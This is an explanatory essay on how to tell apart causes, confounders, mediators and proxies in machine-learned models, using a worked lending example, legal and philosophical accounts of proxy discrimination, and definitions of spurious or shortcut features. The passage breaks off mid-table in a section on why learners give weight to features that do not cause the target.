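# Proxies, Causes and Mediators: Telling Apart What a Learned Model Relies On

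## Causes in the world and causes of a model's output

A machine-learned model predicts an outcome, called the target, from measured properties of a case, called features. A feature can help the prediction because it causes the target, or because a third factor affects both. It can also be a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. A feature that can stand in for another is called a proxy, though authors disagree on the word's exact meaning. High accuracy does not show which of these roles a feature plays. The difference matters when conditions change or when someone asks why two groups of people are treated differently.

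### A lending example

As a running example, suppose a lender wants to predict how much of a loan an applicant will repay. Segregation links an applicant's race to their neighbourhood. Race is also correlated with income. In 2024 the median Black household in the United States had about 60 percent of the income of the median non-Hispanic White household, according to Census figures in *The Racial Gap in Median Income in the United States Is Expanding* (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2025). Neighbourhood and income both affect repayment. Taste in music is correlated with race but does not affect any of the other variables. The lender's model scores applicants using features such as neighbourhood, income and taste in music, but not race. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) also uses zip code and music interests as examples of features that might stand in for race.

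Some evidence suggests that neighbourhood affects repayment. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues studied people who moved and attributed around half of the differences in delinquency across hometowns to childhood exposure to the place. Income and wealth account for at most 10–35 percent of the gaps across groups. The hometown finding concerns where people grew up, so it is stronger evidence for an effect of place than for an effect of the address on a loan application.

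A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow:

- race → neighbourhood → repayment
- race → income → repayment
- race → taste in music

Most of the graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be weak, whereas omitting one assumes there is no influence at all. This graph has no arrow from taste to repayment. It also has none between neighbourhood and income, which is a simplification.

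A structural causal model adds the quantities. It gives every variable an assignment that produces its value from its direct causes and from noise, meaning all the influences outside the model. The numbers below are invented, with two racial groups of equal size:

- race := 1 for white applicants, 0 for Black applicants
- neighbourhood (1 = better-off) := the same value as race in 80 percent of cases, the other value in 20 percent
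- taste (1 = a genre more popular with white applicants) := likewise, by a separate draw
- income, in tens of thousands of dollars := 6 + 4 × race + noise
- repayment, in percent of the loan := 40 + 10 × neighbourhood + 3 × income + noise

The sign := marks the direction of causation. Solving the last line for income would be valid algebra, but the result would misrepresent the causes, since paying back a loan does not raise last year's salary.

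### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Among the lender's past borrowers in this model, those with taste 1 repaid 74.4 percent on average and those with taste 0 repaid 63.6 percent. The 10.8-point gap is real and helps predict repayment. It arises because four in five borrowers with taste 1 are white, and white borrowers repay 78 percent on average, compared with 60 percent for Black borrowers.

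An intervention, by contrast, sets a variable directly. To find the effect of do(taste = 1), we replace the assignment for taste with the constant 1 and leave every other line unchanged. This removes the arrow into taste from the graph. Taste does not appear in the line for repayment, so average repayment is 69 percent under both do(taste = 1) and do(taste = 0). Taste therefore has no effect on average repayment, despite the observed difference of 10.8 points.

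Race is a confounder here, a common cause that makes taste and repayment move together although neither affects the other. Confounding can also make a real effect look larger. Borrowers in better-off neighbourhoods repaid 17.2 points more than the others, but the line for repayment gives neighbourhood an effect of 10 points. The other 7.2 points come from income, which is higher in those neighbourhoods because more of the residents are white. Comparing borrowers of the same race brings the difference back to 10 points, because it blocks the route from neighbourhood back to race and on through income to repayment, which Pearl calls a back-door path.

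Adjusting for a mediator in the same way would give the wrong total effect. Income lies on the path from race to repayment. An analyst who compares Black and white borrowers with equal incomes finds a gap of 6 points, although the full effect of race in this model is 18 points, because the comparison removes the part of the effect that goes through income. No statistical test can reveal this mistake, since income correlates with both race and repayment, just as a confounder would. Pearl uses this to show why confounding has no purely statistical definition, because any variable on the causal path would also satisfy it.

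Suppose instead that neighbourhood and repayment are related only through income. Living in a better-off area may lead to better-paid work, which would make income a mediator, or better-paid people may be able to afford better-off areas, which would make income a confounder. Either way, neighbourhood and repayment are independent among people with equal incomes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call causal graphs like these two Markov equivalent. Conditional independences in observational data cannot tell them apart, though further assumptions about the form of the relationships sometimes can. A programme that helped families move to better-off areas would raise repayment only if income is a mediator.

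Even with the right graph, we must also assume that changing one assignment leaves the rest intact. Wang and colleagues call this autonomy and point out that real systems do not always have it. For example, moving one family to a better-off area probably wouldn't change the area, but moving ten thousand might.

Interventions concern what would happen if somebody acted on a population, while a counterfactual concerns a particular case whose outcome is already known. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which someone is offered $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, guesses heads, and loses. Guessing tails instead of heads has no effect on average winnings, but it would have won this person $10,000 because the coin landed tails.

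*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out the standard calculation in three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Suppose a borrower from a poorer neighbourhood (value 0) with an income of $70,000 repaid 58 percent. The model gives 40 + 0 + 21 = 61 percent, so abduction sets this borrower's noise term at −3. Action changes income to $100,000. Prediction keeps the noise at −3 and gives a repayment of 40 + 0 + 30 − 3 = 67 percent. The answer is exact only because the equations are known and linear. Pearl notes that in nonlinear models it also depends on how the noise is distributed. A lender cannot check the answer by making the same loan to the same person twice.

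### What changes the score

The score is another variable with its own assignment. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) draw a predictor as a node with arrows coming in from its inputs and none going out. This leaves out any effects of the score itself, such as when lenders charge low scorers more interest and so make repayment harder.

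Consider two lenders, each with unlimited data and the most accurate model its features allow. The first has neighbourhood, income and taste on file. Its model is

score := 40 + 10 × neighbourhood + 3 × income.

Taste has a weight of zero, because it adds nothing once neighbourhood and income are known. As Tschantz observes, an arrow from an input to a model does not show that the input has any effect, since the model may ignore it. The second lender has no income data. Its best model is

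score := 58.7 + 15.3 × neighbourhood + 5.3 × taste.

Taste now has a weight of 5.3 points, though it has no effect on repayment. It helps the model predict repayment because it is correlated with race, and through race with income, which is missing from the model. The weight on neighbourhood also includes part of income's effect, so at 15.3 it overstates neighbourhood's real effect by half.

Observing an input and intervening on it also give different results for the score. At the second lender, applicants with taste 1 score 10.8 points higher on average than applicants with taste 0. Changing only the taste entry on an application from 0 to 1 raises the score by 5.3 points. The other 5.5 points arise because people with taste 1 more often live in better-off neighbourhoods, which the model also rewards. The difference disappears when every input is fixed. An applicant with neighbourhood 1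 and taste 1 scores 79.3, whether the lender finds those values on the form or types them in. Tschantz explains that conditioning on one input brings in information about the others, and that there is none left to add once all the inputs are known. When only some inputs are fixed, observing and intervening generally give different results.

Whether a feature causes repayment is a separate question from whether it causes the score. For the second lender, the four combinations of answers are as follows.

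| Feature | Causes repayment? | Causes the score? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | Yes | Yes | A real influence, and an input with a large weight |
| Income | Yes | No | A real influence that the lender does not record |
| Taste in music | No | Yes | Helps prediction only through its link with race |
| Favourite sport | No | No | Tracks race as well, but is not on the form |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If favourite sport correlates with race, it also correlates with repayment and with the score, and a search for correlations would flag both relationships.

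Race is hard to place in the table. It is not an input, so changing an entry on the form does not affect the score through race. But race does affect the score indirectly, through neighbourhood and taste, and white applicants at the second lender score about 12 points higher on average. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that interventions on race are notoriously hard to conceptualise. The arrows out of race in this example are best read as shorthand for segregation, unequal pay and other social processes.

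"Intervening on a feature" can therefore mean changing a person's true feature or changing the value that goes into the algorithm. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the true feature and the input value separate names. Typing a different neighbourhood into the second lender's form adds 15.3 points to the score without changing repayment, whereas moving the applicant there adds the same 15.3 points to the score and 10 to repayment. In a less simplified example, the move might also raise income. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes this complication even for models that rely only on direct causes.

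This distinction affects software that explains predictions. Many such tools compute Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds as the features become known in different orders. The tool has to fill in the features that are not yet known, and it can draw them either from cases that resemble the known part or from the whole population. Janzing and colleagues consider a model that copies its first input and ignores its second, where the two inputs are always equal. Drawing from similar cases gives the ignored input half the credit, while drawing from the whole population gives it none, which is correct about the model.

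Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in health survey data. They trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and the first method still assigned body mass index some importance because it correlates with features the model did use. They argue that the choice of method should depend on the question. Using peer-to-peer loan data, they replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the most important. The second method's ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, but the test did not measure whether anyone would have repaid. They also simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes. The first method recovered more of the true causes in this test, since their model had dropped some genes that were closely correlated with ones it kept. Spreading credit across correlated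 genes gives a better list for further experiments, but the correlations are still not evidence of cause.

A real cause can also be in a model's data without affecting its output. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the simplest case, a chain in which one variable affects the outcome only through a second. If schooling affects repayment only by raising income, a model that uses income can drop schooling without losing accuracy, although better schooling would still improve repayment. A different problem arises with duplicate features, as when a lender stores the same income in two columns. If one model uses the first column and another averages the two, their predictions are the same for every real applicant, so no amount of ordinary data can show which columns a model relies on. Entering different values in the two columns would show it, but that means testing the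 model on an applicant who cannot exist.

A model's weights can be read as effects in the world only under certain conditions. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats the effect of changing an input on the model's output as inherently associational, and studies when it does indicate a direct cause. Unobserved features limit when those conditions hold, as the two lenders show. The first lender's weights of 10 and 3 equal the true effects. Without income, every remaining weight is wrong as an estimate of an effect, though the predictions are still the best available.

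### Whether the decision may use the feature

Whether the lender may use the feature is a third, normative question, which the causal answers inform but cannot settle. Tschantz leaves the choice of attributes that should have no proxies to domain experts, democratic processes and public opinion. Kilbertus and colleagues build the choice into their method. They initially define a proxy as a variable downstream of the protected attribute that someone has decided to label a proxy, and they also leave people to decide which variables have an acceptable influence.

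Statistical fairness criteria also involve this kind of choice. According to Raskutti and colleagues, each one specifies a sense in which race should be irrelevant. The second lender's model passes if the only requirement is that race not be an input, but it fails demographic parity, which requires scores to be statistically independent of race.

People can still disagree about whether a model is fair when it relies only on real causes of repayment. The first lender's model does this and gives no weight to taste in music, yet its average scores differ by 18 points between the groups, compared with 12 for the lender that uses taste. Of those 18 points, 12 come through income and 6 through neighbourhood. Two people who agree on every arrow in the graph can still object to different parts of this gap. Someone who accepts income but not neighbourhood as a fair basis for lending will object to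 the 6 points, while someone who regards the income gap as itself a product of discrimination may object to all 18.

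## What makes one feature a proxy for another

At the second lender, taste in music looks like a clear proxy for race, because the model uses it only for the information it carries about race. Neighbourhood is harder to classify because it carries just as much information about race but also affects repayment. Whether it counts as a proxy depends on the definition, and the definitions in use conflict. Below, P stands for the feature that may be a proxy and S for the attribute it may stand in for, usually a protected one such as race.

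### The elements of a proxy

Tschantz analyzed existing definitions of "proxy" and found seven recurring relationships between P, S and the model's output. No set of them is clearly necessary and sufficient for something to be a proxy. Tschantz thinks the word fits better when more of them hold and when each holds more strongly. All seven hold for taste in music at the second lender.

| Element | What has to hold | Taste at the second lender |
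|---|---|---|
| Capacity | P carries information about S | Four in five applicants with taste 1 are white |
| Proxy use | P helps to produce the score | Changing the entry moves the score by 5.3 points |
| Target unused | The model does not use S itself | Race is not an input |
| Bottom-line impact | Scores differ with S | White applicants score 12.4 points higher on average |
| Consequential use | The use of P contributes to that difference | Taste contributes 3.2 of the 12.4 points |
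| Capacity-induced use | The model uses P because P carries information about S | Taste predicts repayment only through its link with race |
| Substitution | The model uses P because it does not use S | With race as an input, the weight on taste falls to zero |

In the name of the third element, "target" means S, and not the outcome that the model predicts.

Capacity alone is a low bar, because almost any two interesting variables correlate at least weakly. The strength of the correlation also depends on where one measures it. Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates strongly with S in the United States and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia or in the world as a whole. It is unclear whether the feature is a proxy in a hiring tool marketed worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta. Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as something downstream of the protected attribute, but neither variable has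 to cause the other. In Tschantz's counterexample, Walmart uses willingness to gather shopping carts as a sign that a worker will not have expensive health care, and good health causes both.

Features can also predict an attribute better together than separately. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) repeats a distinction between simple proxies, which are single features, and complex proxies, which are sets of features jointly linked to the attribute. In the lending example, 80 percent of applicants with neighbourhood 1 are white, compared with 94 percent of those who also have taste 1.

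A definition that requires both capacity and use still counts some odd cases as proxies. The allele that causes sickle-cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, so a genetic test for it carries information about race. If a model predicts the disease from the test, the test meets both requirements, yet Tschantz finds it strange to call it a proxy for race. A stricter definition, which Tschantz takes from Kraemer and colleagues, requires S to be more strongly associated with the outcome than P is. The genetic test fails this requirement because it predicts the disease far better than race does. Neighbourhood narrowly meets it, because average repayment differs by 18 points between racial groups and 17.2 points between the two kinds of neighbourhood.

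The last three elements in the table are second-order, meaning that one relationship has to bring about another. An auditor can test whether the use of taste is consequential by removing taste and seeing whether the racial gap in scores shrinks. The size of the drop depends on how the auditor removes it. If every applicant gets the average value for taste and the model is kept fixed, the gap falls from 12.4 points to 9.2. If the lender retrains the model without taste, the gap falls only to 10.3, because the new model puts more weight on neighbourhood. As Tschantz explains, an auditor should keep the model fixed to study what that model does with a feature, and retrain it to study what the learning algorithm does with one.

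Substitution and capacity-induced use often occur together, but Tschantz describes a case of each without the other. To put the case of substitution alone in terms of lending, suppose that race and an expensive reference check both predict repayment, and that the check's results are unrelated to race. A lender that needs only moderate accuracy would prefer to use race, which costs less to record, and pays for the check only because the law rules out race. The check substitutes for race, but its use cannot be capacity-induced because it carries no information about race. Few people would object to using the check, so substitution alone is a poor sign of wrongdoing.

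In the opposite case, a learning algorithm puts some weight on every permitted feature that correlates with the outcome, as ridge regression tends to do. The algorithm uses taste in music because taste correlates with race and race correlates with repayment. It would still use taste if the lender added race to the inputs, so taste is not substituting for race, even though its capacity to do so explains why the algorithm uses it.

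Auditors often test for substitution by training the model with and without S and comparing the weights on P. When the second lender adds race to its inputs, its best model becomes

score := 58 + 10 × neighbourhood + 12 × race.

The weight on taste has fallen from 5.3 to zero, and the weight on neighbourhood from 15.3 to 10. By this test, taste was purely a proxy for race, and neighbourhood was about one-third a proxy. The test assumes that the algorithm shifts weight to whichever variable is more closely tied to the outcome. Tschantz shows how this assumption can fail when two features are equally informative. Ridge regression may give either feature a weight of 1 when it is the only input, but 0.5 when both are included. Whichever feature the auditor starts with then appears to be a proxy for the other.

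### Measuring proxy use inside a model

A model can also construct a proxy from inputs that look harmless. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017) therefore defines proxy use in terms of a program's intermediate computations. The result of such a computation must be strongly associated with the protected information and must influence the program's output. A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the idea to discrimination and adds algorithms that detect and remove proxy use in learned models.

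For a perfect proxy, association requires that P and S determine each other. A quantitative version allows degrees of association. Influence means that changing P alone can change the output of the model m, that is, m(x, p) ≠ m(x, p′) for some values x of the other inputs and some values p and p′ of the proxy.

Tschantz illustrates the two-way requirement with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. The room a person uses is a perfect proxy for sex. The locker number also reveals sex, but it is not a perfect proxy because it can't be worked out from a person's sex. Datta and colleagues hold that a program given the locker number can compute the room from it, and that the room is then the proxy. An auditor can therefore distinguish this program from one that uses the number only to tell whether the locker is in the top or bottom row, which involves no proxy for sex.

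In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) extend the definition to models that output a weighted sum of features. They look for a part of the model that correlates closely with the protected attribute and influences the output. For example, the second lender's score contains the expression 5.3 × neighbourhood + 5.3 × taste, which has a correlation of 0.73 with race, compared with 0.6 for either feature alone. Looking at one feature at a time would understate how much information about race goes into the score.

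Like capacity and use in general, the definition doesn't establish that a feature influences a prediction because of what it is a proxy for. Suppose a model uses a gym member's locker room to predict which exit they want to be picked up at. The room is a perfect proxy for sex, but it influences the prediction because of its location. A feature can also have influence without any overall effect. If a model adds P to a second feature that P always sets to −P, changing P alone changes the output, but in the actual population the two cancel.

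### Three accounts and three cases

An account of proxies therefore has to explain why P is useful, or how it came to be used. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) sorts existing accounts into statistical, historical and intentional ones, and tests them on cases.

- **Facebook group.** The law bars life insurers from using genetic information. An insurer's algorithm has no genetic test results, but it uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease.
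- **Unintentional redlining.** Redlining was the practice of refusing loans in certain areas, often because Black people lived there. Here a bank trains a model on data without race, the model uses zip code to predict repayment, and Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately lose access to loans.
- **Veterans' preference.** Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. In 1979, when the US Supreme Court decided *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, 97.7 percent of veterans were men, and the military still kept women out of most positions.

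Hellman does not run every account on the third case, but the definitions imply an answer.

| Account | Facebook group | Zip code | Veteran status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy, if the aim was to reward service |
| Historical | Not a proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
| Intentional | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

*Proxy Discrimination* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the statistical account. As Hellman states it, for P to be a proxy for S, P must correlate with S and must predict the outcome only because of that correlation. P should therefore stop predicting the outcome once we control for S. The Facebook group easily qualifies, because among people with the same genetic predisposition, membership would probably not help an insurer predict future claims. Zip code does not qualify, because it also correlates with wealth and income and so would still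 predict repayment among people of the same race, as neighbourhood does in the lending example.

This objection depends on the word "only", which excludes zip code, the example most people think of first. In the definition that Tschantz quotes from Prince and Schwarcz, a practice's usefulness has to derive "at least in part" from its disparate impact. Zip code would qualify under that wording, since part of its predictive power comes from its link with race, but income might qualify too. A lender with nothing but income on file would give it slightly too much weight, because people with higher incomes are more often white and so more often live in better-off neighbourhoods. This looser definition includes nearly everything a lender would want to use.

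The veterans' preference was not a prediction, so whether veteran status was a proxy for sex depends on the legislature's aim. If the aim was to reward military service, the preference would have worked just as well had half of all veterans been women, and veteran status was not a proxy. If the aim was to keep women out, the preference worked because most veterans were men, and veteran status was a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz call the second case intentional proxy discrimination. They treat a learning algorithm's use of a proxy to improve accuracy as unintentional proxy discrimination.

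*Now You See Me Now You Don't* objects to tests that need data on the outcome, because they tie a feature's status as a proxy to one prediction task and ignore its overall relationship with group membership. The paper proposes a measure of capacity that applies to different types of feature and to rare groups, and a way to reduce a feature's capacity without deleting it. Both are useful to a bank that screens its data before choosing a task. When judging a particular use of a feature, though, it seems right that its status as a proxy should depend on the task. Otherwise the sickle-cell test would be a proxy for race even when a doctor uses it to diagnose sickle-cell anaemia.

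The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives the historical account in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies* the following year. Johnson asks what it means for an algorithm that sees only neutral features to decide on the basis of protected ones. Johnson answers that acts of discrimination against the protected class must have started a causal chain that explains why using the neutral feature picks out the people it does. The paper's subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", plays on a technical sense of the word. In philosophy of mind, a state is intentional if it is about something, and Johnson argues that a feature can be about a protected class even if nobody intended it. If an algorithm represents the protected class explicitly, Johnson considers this ordinary discrimination.

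This account covers unintentional redlining, because past discrimination helps to explain who lives where and how wealthy they are. It also makes veteran status a proxy for sex, since the military's exclusion of women explains why a preference for veterans selected men. It does not easily cover the Facebook group because, as Hellman points out, people with a genetic predisposition to a disease might seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

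In another abstract of *Proxies Aren't Intentional; They're Intentional*, Johnson states the criterion more broadly, requiring only that the protected class explain why the algorithm picks out the individuals it does. That would cover the Facebook group, because genetic predisposition explains why many of the members joined. It would also drop the appeal to past discrimination, which is the main difference between Johnson's account and a statistical one.

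Hellman highlights a further consequence of Johnson's view, that P need not correlate with S today. A district that lenders avoided decades ago because its residents were Black may still be poor after most of those residents have left. A model that marks the district down could be using a proxy for race, even if its current residents are no more likely to be Black than anyone else. Tschantz would not use the word "proxy" where there is no capacity at all. An audit that began by looking for correlations would miss the case.

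On the intentional account, P is a proxy only if someone chose it to select people with S. In *Feeney* the Court asked whether the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women. Adopting it while knowing about that effect was not enough to make the law sex discrimination. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), "proxy discrimination" in the United States originally meant deliberate choices of this kind by human decision-makers.

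Under the intentional account, learned models use almost no proxies. The insurer did not tell its algorithm to look for people with a disease, nor did the bank tell its algorithm to look for Black borrowers. *What Is a Proxy and Why Is It a Problem?* draws a similar contrast with redlining, since a learned model does not use zip codes for the reason that lenders once did. People who think the Facebook group is an obvious proxy will take this result as evidence against the intentional account, while those who think discrimination requires a motive will take it as a reason to describe the problem differently.

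Hellman notes that all three accounts are explanatory in some sense. They differ on whether the explanation must be a present correlation with S, past discrimination against people with S, or someone's purpose.

### Proxy as a normative label

Hellman doubts that further cases could settle which account is right, because "proxy" is a concept people use to make sense of the world, and they use it for all three relationships. Hellman argues that when readers consider the Facebook group, they are really asking whether an insurer that uses membership should be treated like one that uses genetic tests. This suggests a normative definition, on which P is a proxy for S if P should be treated as if it were S in evaluating the action at issue. Under this definition, using a proxy for S has to meet the same demanding standard of justification as using S itself, but it is not always wrong.

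Whether P should be treated as S depends on the context. Suppose Sarah cannot attend a club meeting and signs a form that lets Paul vote for her. Paul is her proxy because she chose him, whether or not their opinions correlate. If the rules instead let the club's president choose Sarah's stand-in and gave Sarah no say in the vote, the stand-in would still be a proxy under the rules. Hellman argues that this person should not count as Sarah for the purpose of voting, because voters are supposed to exercise their own autonomy.

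For discrimination, the corresponding question is what it means to treat someone worse "because of" race. Hellman's example is Jack, who consciously rejects race as a factor in hiring but unconsciously sees a Black candidate, Jamal, as less qualified than a white one, and hires the white candidate. Jack discriminated by race if "because of" refers to causes, but not if it refers to the reasons he acted on. On the reasons view, only intentional proxies count, so there are hardly any in machine learning unless some of what an algorithm does is enough like acting for a reason. The causes view is compatible with all three accounts. Davies and Douglas (2020) argue in *Learning to Discriminate* that, in criminal sentencing, whether using a perfect proxy for race is as wrong as explicit racial profiling also depends on one's account of discrimination.

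Deciding whether a feature is a proxy also requires a view about why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman, who takes the causes view, holds that race and sex need protection because treating people differently on those grounds is more likely to demean them. On this view, a model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is using a proxy for sex, since excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Also on this view, a preference for students whose parents did not go to college is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to admit more Black and Latino students. Zip code falls in between. Hellman finds it plausible to call it a proxy for race in lending because the history of redlining is widely known and affects what refusing a loan expresses. Johnson thinks that history would matter even if everyone had forgotten it.

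Hellman does not say how this view applies to the Facebook group, and turning down a member of a support group does not obviously demean anyone. Other reasons for protecting genetic information would give a clearer answer. Prince and Schwarcz discuss several aims of anti-discrimination law, including sharing risk across society and avoiding discouraging socially valuable behaviour. Both are reasons to treat membership like a genetic test. If insurers could use membership, healthy people would pay less at the expense of those with the disease, and patients might avoid support groups for fear of losing their insurance.

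Hellman also objects to Johnson's method. Johnson intends a descriptive theory of when a feature is really about a protected class, but tests it on cases that feel "morally dubious", assuming that such cases probably involve a robust explanatory connection to the class. Hellman replies that these feelings may instead reflect whether the feature ought to be treated as the protected class, in which case Johnson has been describing a normative concept.

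Johnson already concedes that the heuristic is fallible, and could answer that a moral reaction can be evidence of something that is not itself moral, just as pain is evidence of an injury but is not the injury itself. For this reply to work, Johnson has to accept the theory's results even where the moral reaction is absent. For example, if past discrimination explains why the preference for students whose parents did not go to college selects more Black students, Johnson's criterion should make that preference a proxy for race, even for people who see nothing wrong with it. The Facebook group is a harder case for Johnson because it feels dubious to many people but past discrimination does not explain it. Johnson has to either reject that reaction or return to the broader criterion.

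Hellman's definition also has a drawback. If calling zip code a proxy means that it should be treated like race, the label cannot also be the reason for treating it that way. Auditors would still need criteria like capacity and use to decide which features to argue about. Tschantz comes close to this position, finding that "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of concerns worth raising but is not enough by itself to separate permitted features from prohibited ones.

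Some disputes about proxies depend on what race or disability is. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* observes that every method of defining racial proxies assumes something about how race and the proxy are related. Hellman discusses the philosopher Lily Hu, who holds that some of the correlations a learning algorithm finds are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. If so, a feature behind such a correlation is more than a stand-in for race. Hellman thinks the normative definition makes this question less pressing. An employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users discriminates by disability whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of it.

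### When the recorded outcome is the proxy

So far the proxy has been an input, but people also use the word for an outcome in the training data that stands in for one nobody can record. Tschantz gives the example of a parole board that wants to know who will reoffend but has records only of who was reconvicted. Some people who reoffend are never caught, and some convictions are mistaken, so reconviction is a proxy target. A prisoner's earlier zip code would be a proxy feature. Tschantz sets the problem of proxy targets aside, but it affects every test that uses outcome data.

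Suppose 40 percent of parolees reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. In the first, half of those who reoffend are reconvicted. In the second, which has more police, three-quarters are. The reconviction rates are therefore 20 and 30 percent, and an accurate model of reconviction will rate parolees in the second neighbourhood as riskier. If Black parolees are more likely to live there, they will get worse scores on average, although they are no more likely to reoffend. This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups.

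Prince and Schwarcz's strict test would not flag neighbourhood in this example. The difference in reconviction comes from policing, so neighbourhood would still predict reconviction among people of the same race. Living in the second neighbourhood raises the chance of reconviction, so the feature is linked to a real cause of the recorded outcome, but it has no bearing on whether someone reoffends. More data would only make the model better at predicting reconviction.

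Leaving race out of the inputs does not solve the problem either. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes a case where blinding is not straightforward, involving a widely used algorithm that identifies high-risk patients for resource-intensive care. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

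## Spurious features and causal features

The health-care algorithm had the wrong target, but even a model with the right one can fail if it relies on a feature that stops predicting the target in new places. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) gives the example of a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Some hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others and put their own watermark on every image, so the model can learn to rely on the watermark instead of the lungs. The watermark doesn't help at a hospital that uses a different one or none. Researchers call such a feature spurious, or a shortcut, but they disagree about what makes it one.

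### Rival definitions

By the simplest definition, a spurious feature predicts the target without causing it. That covers the watermark, but also lung opacity, the clouding that doctors look for on the X-ray, because the disease causes the opacity. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static machine learning tasks* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) calls predicting a disease from its symptoms anticausal prediction, since the disease causes the symptoms. A diagnostic model limited to causes would have to use risk factors alone.

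Statisticians usually use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that arises by chance or from a common cause. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, likewise requires that neither the feature nor the class cause the other. Lung opacity is not spurious in this sense, and the watermark may not be either. In Bellamy and colleagues' graph, infection affects which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital determines the watermark. This makes the hospital a mediator and the watermark, like the opacity, an effect of the disease.

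Bellamy and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a feature that at least one open path connects to the target in the training data but not where the model will be used. An open path is a route through the causal graph that creates an association between two variables. The watermark is a shortcut because the path through the hospital does not exist elsewhere, while lung opacity is not, because COVID-19 clouds the lungs at any hospital. Whether a feature is a shortcut thus depends on where the developer plans to use the model. Bellamy and colleagues argue that only causal knowledge can tell the two kinds of feature apart, since both predict equally well in training.

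On this definition, even a cause can be a shortcut if it affects the target in the training setting but not in the new one. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, mention research suggesting that smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. Conversely, a feature that does not cause the target can have a stable relationship with it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. A model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night, even though lighting up the coast would not change them.

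Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found very few that used a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, did not generalize, was not what a human would use, or could cause harm. All four objections apply to a pneumonia model that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on patients during X-rays. In other cases only some of them apply, and they call for different remedies.

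In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) define shortcuts by a model's mistakes. One of their examples is a set of coloured digits, where the model has to decide whether a digit is below 5, and the colour usually matches the answer. The digit's group is the core feature, which means that two images share it exactly when they share the correct label. To find out whether colour is a shortcut, they compare pairs of images on which colour and digit conflict:

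- For two digits from the same group in different colours, the model should give the same answer.
- For two digits from different groups in the same colour, it should give different answers.

The model's shortcut bias is the average of its error rates on these two kinds of pair. The bias is 1 for a model that uses only colour and 0 for one that uses only the digit.

This definition doesn't refer to causes or to a second environment, and it classifies lung opacity differently. Suppose a model diagnoses COVID-19 exactly when the lungs look cloudy. It will give different answers for two infected patients if only one has cloudy lungs, and the same answer for an infected and an uninfected patient who both have clear lungs. If some core feature matches the true diagnosis in every patient, opacity is a shortcut relative to that feature, even though opacity's link with the disease is the same in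 every environment.

Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut, and that whenever a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut. Their definition of a shortcut covers ordinary mistakes as well as reliance on a misleading cue, because a model's own output, treated as a feature, meets it unless the model always gives the same answer. The second result therefore does not show that every such model relies on a misleading cue. For choosing what to remove from a model, it seems more useful to reserve "spurious" for features that do not cause the target and whose link with it may fail elsewhere, which includes the watermark but not lung opacity.

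### Why learners give weight to non-causes

A learner can put weight on a feature that does not cause the target because doing so improves its predictions. Suppose a cause M has variance 1 and fully determines the target, so that Y = M. A proxy P equals M plus independent noise of variance 1. Changing P does not change Y. If the learner has an exact measurement of M, linear regression gives M a weight of 1 and P a weight of 0, because P adds no further information about Y.

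Now suppose that the measurement of M also contains independent noise of variance 1. The measured M and P each have variance 2, and their covariance with each other and with Y is 1. The best weights, a for the measured M and b for P, solve

2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1,

so both are 1/3. The learner can no longer tell the cause from the proxy, because each is now M plus the same amount of noise. Using both is better than using either alone, since their errors partly cancel.

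| Noise variance in measured M | Weight on measured M | Weight on P | Mean squared error with both | Mean squared error without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
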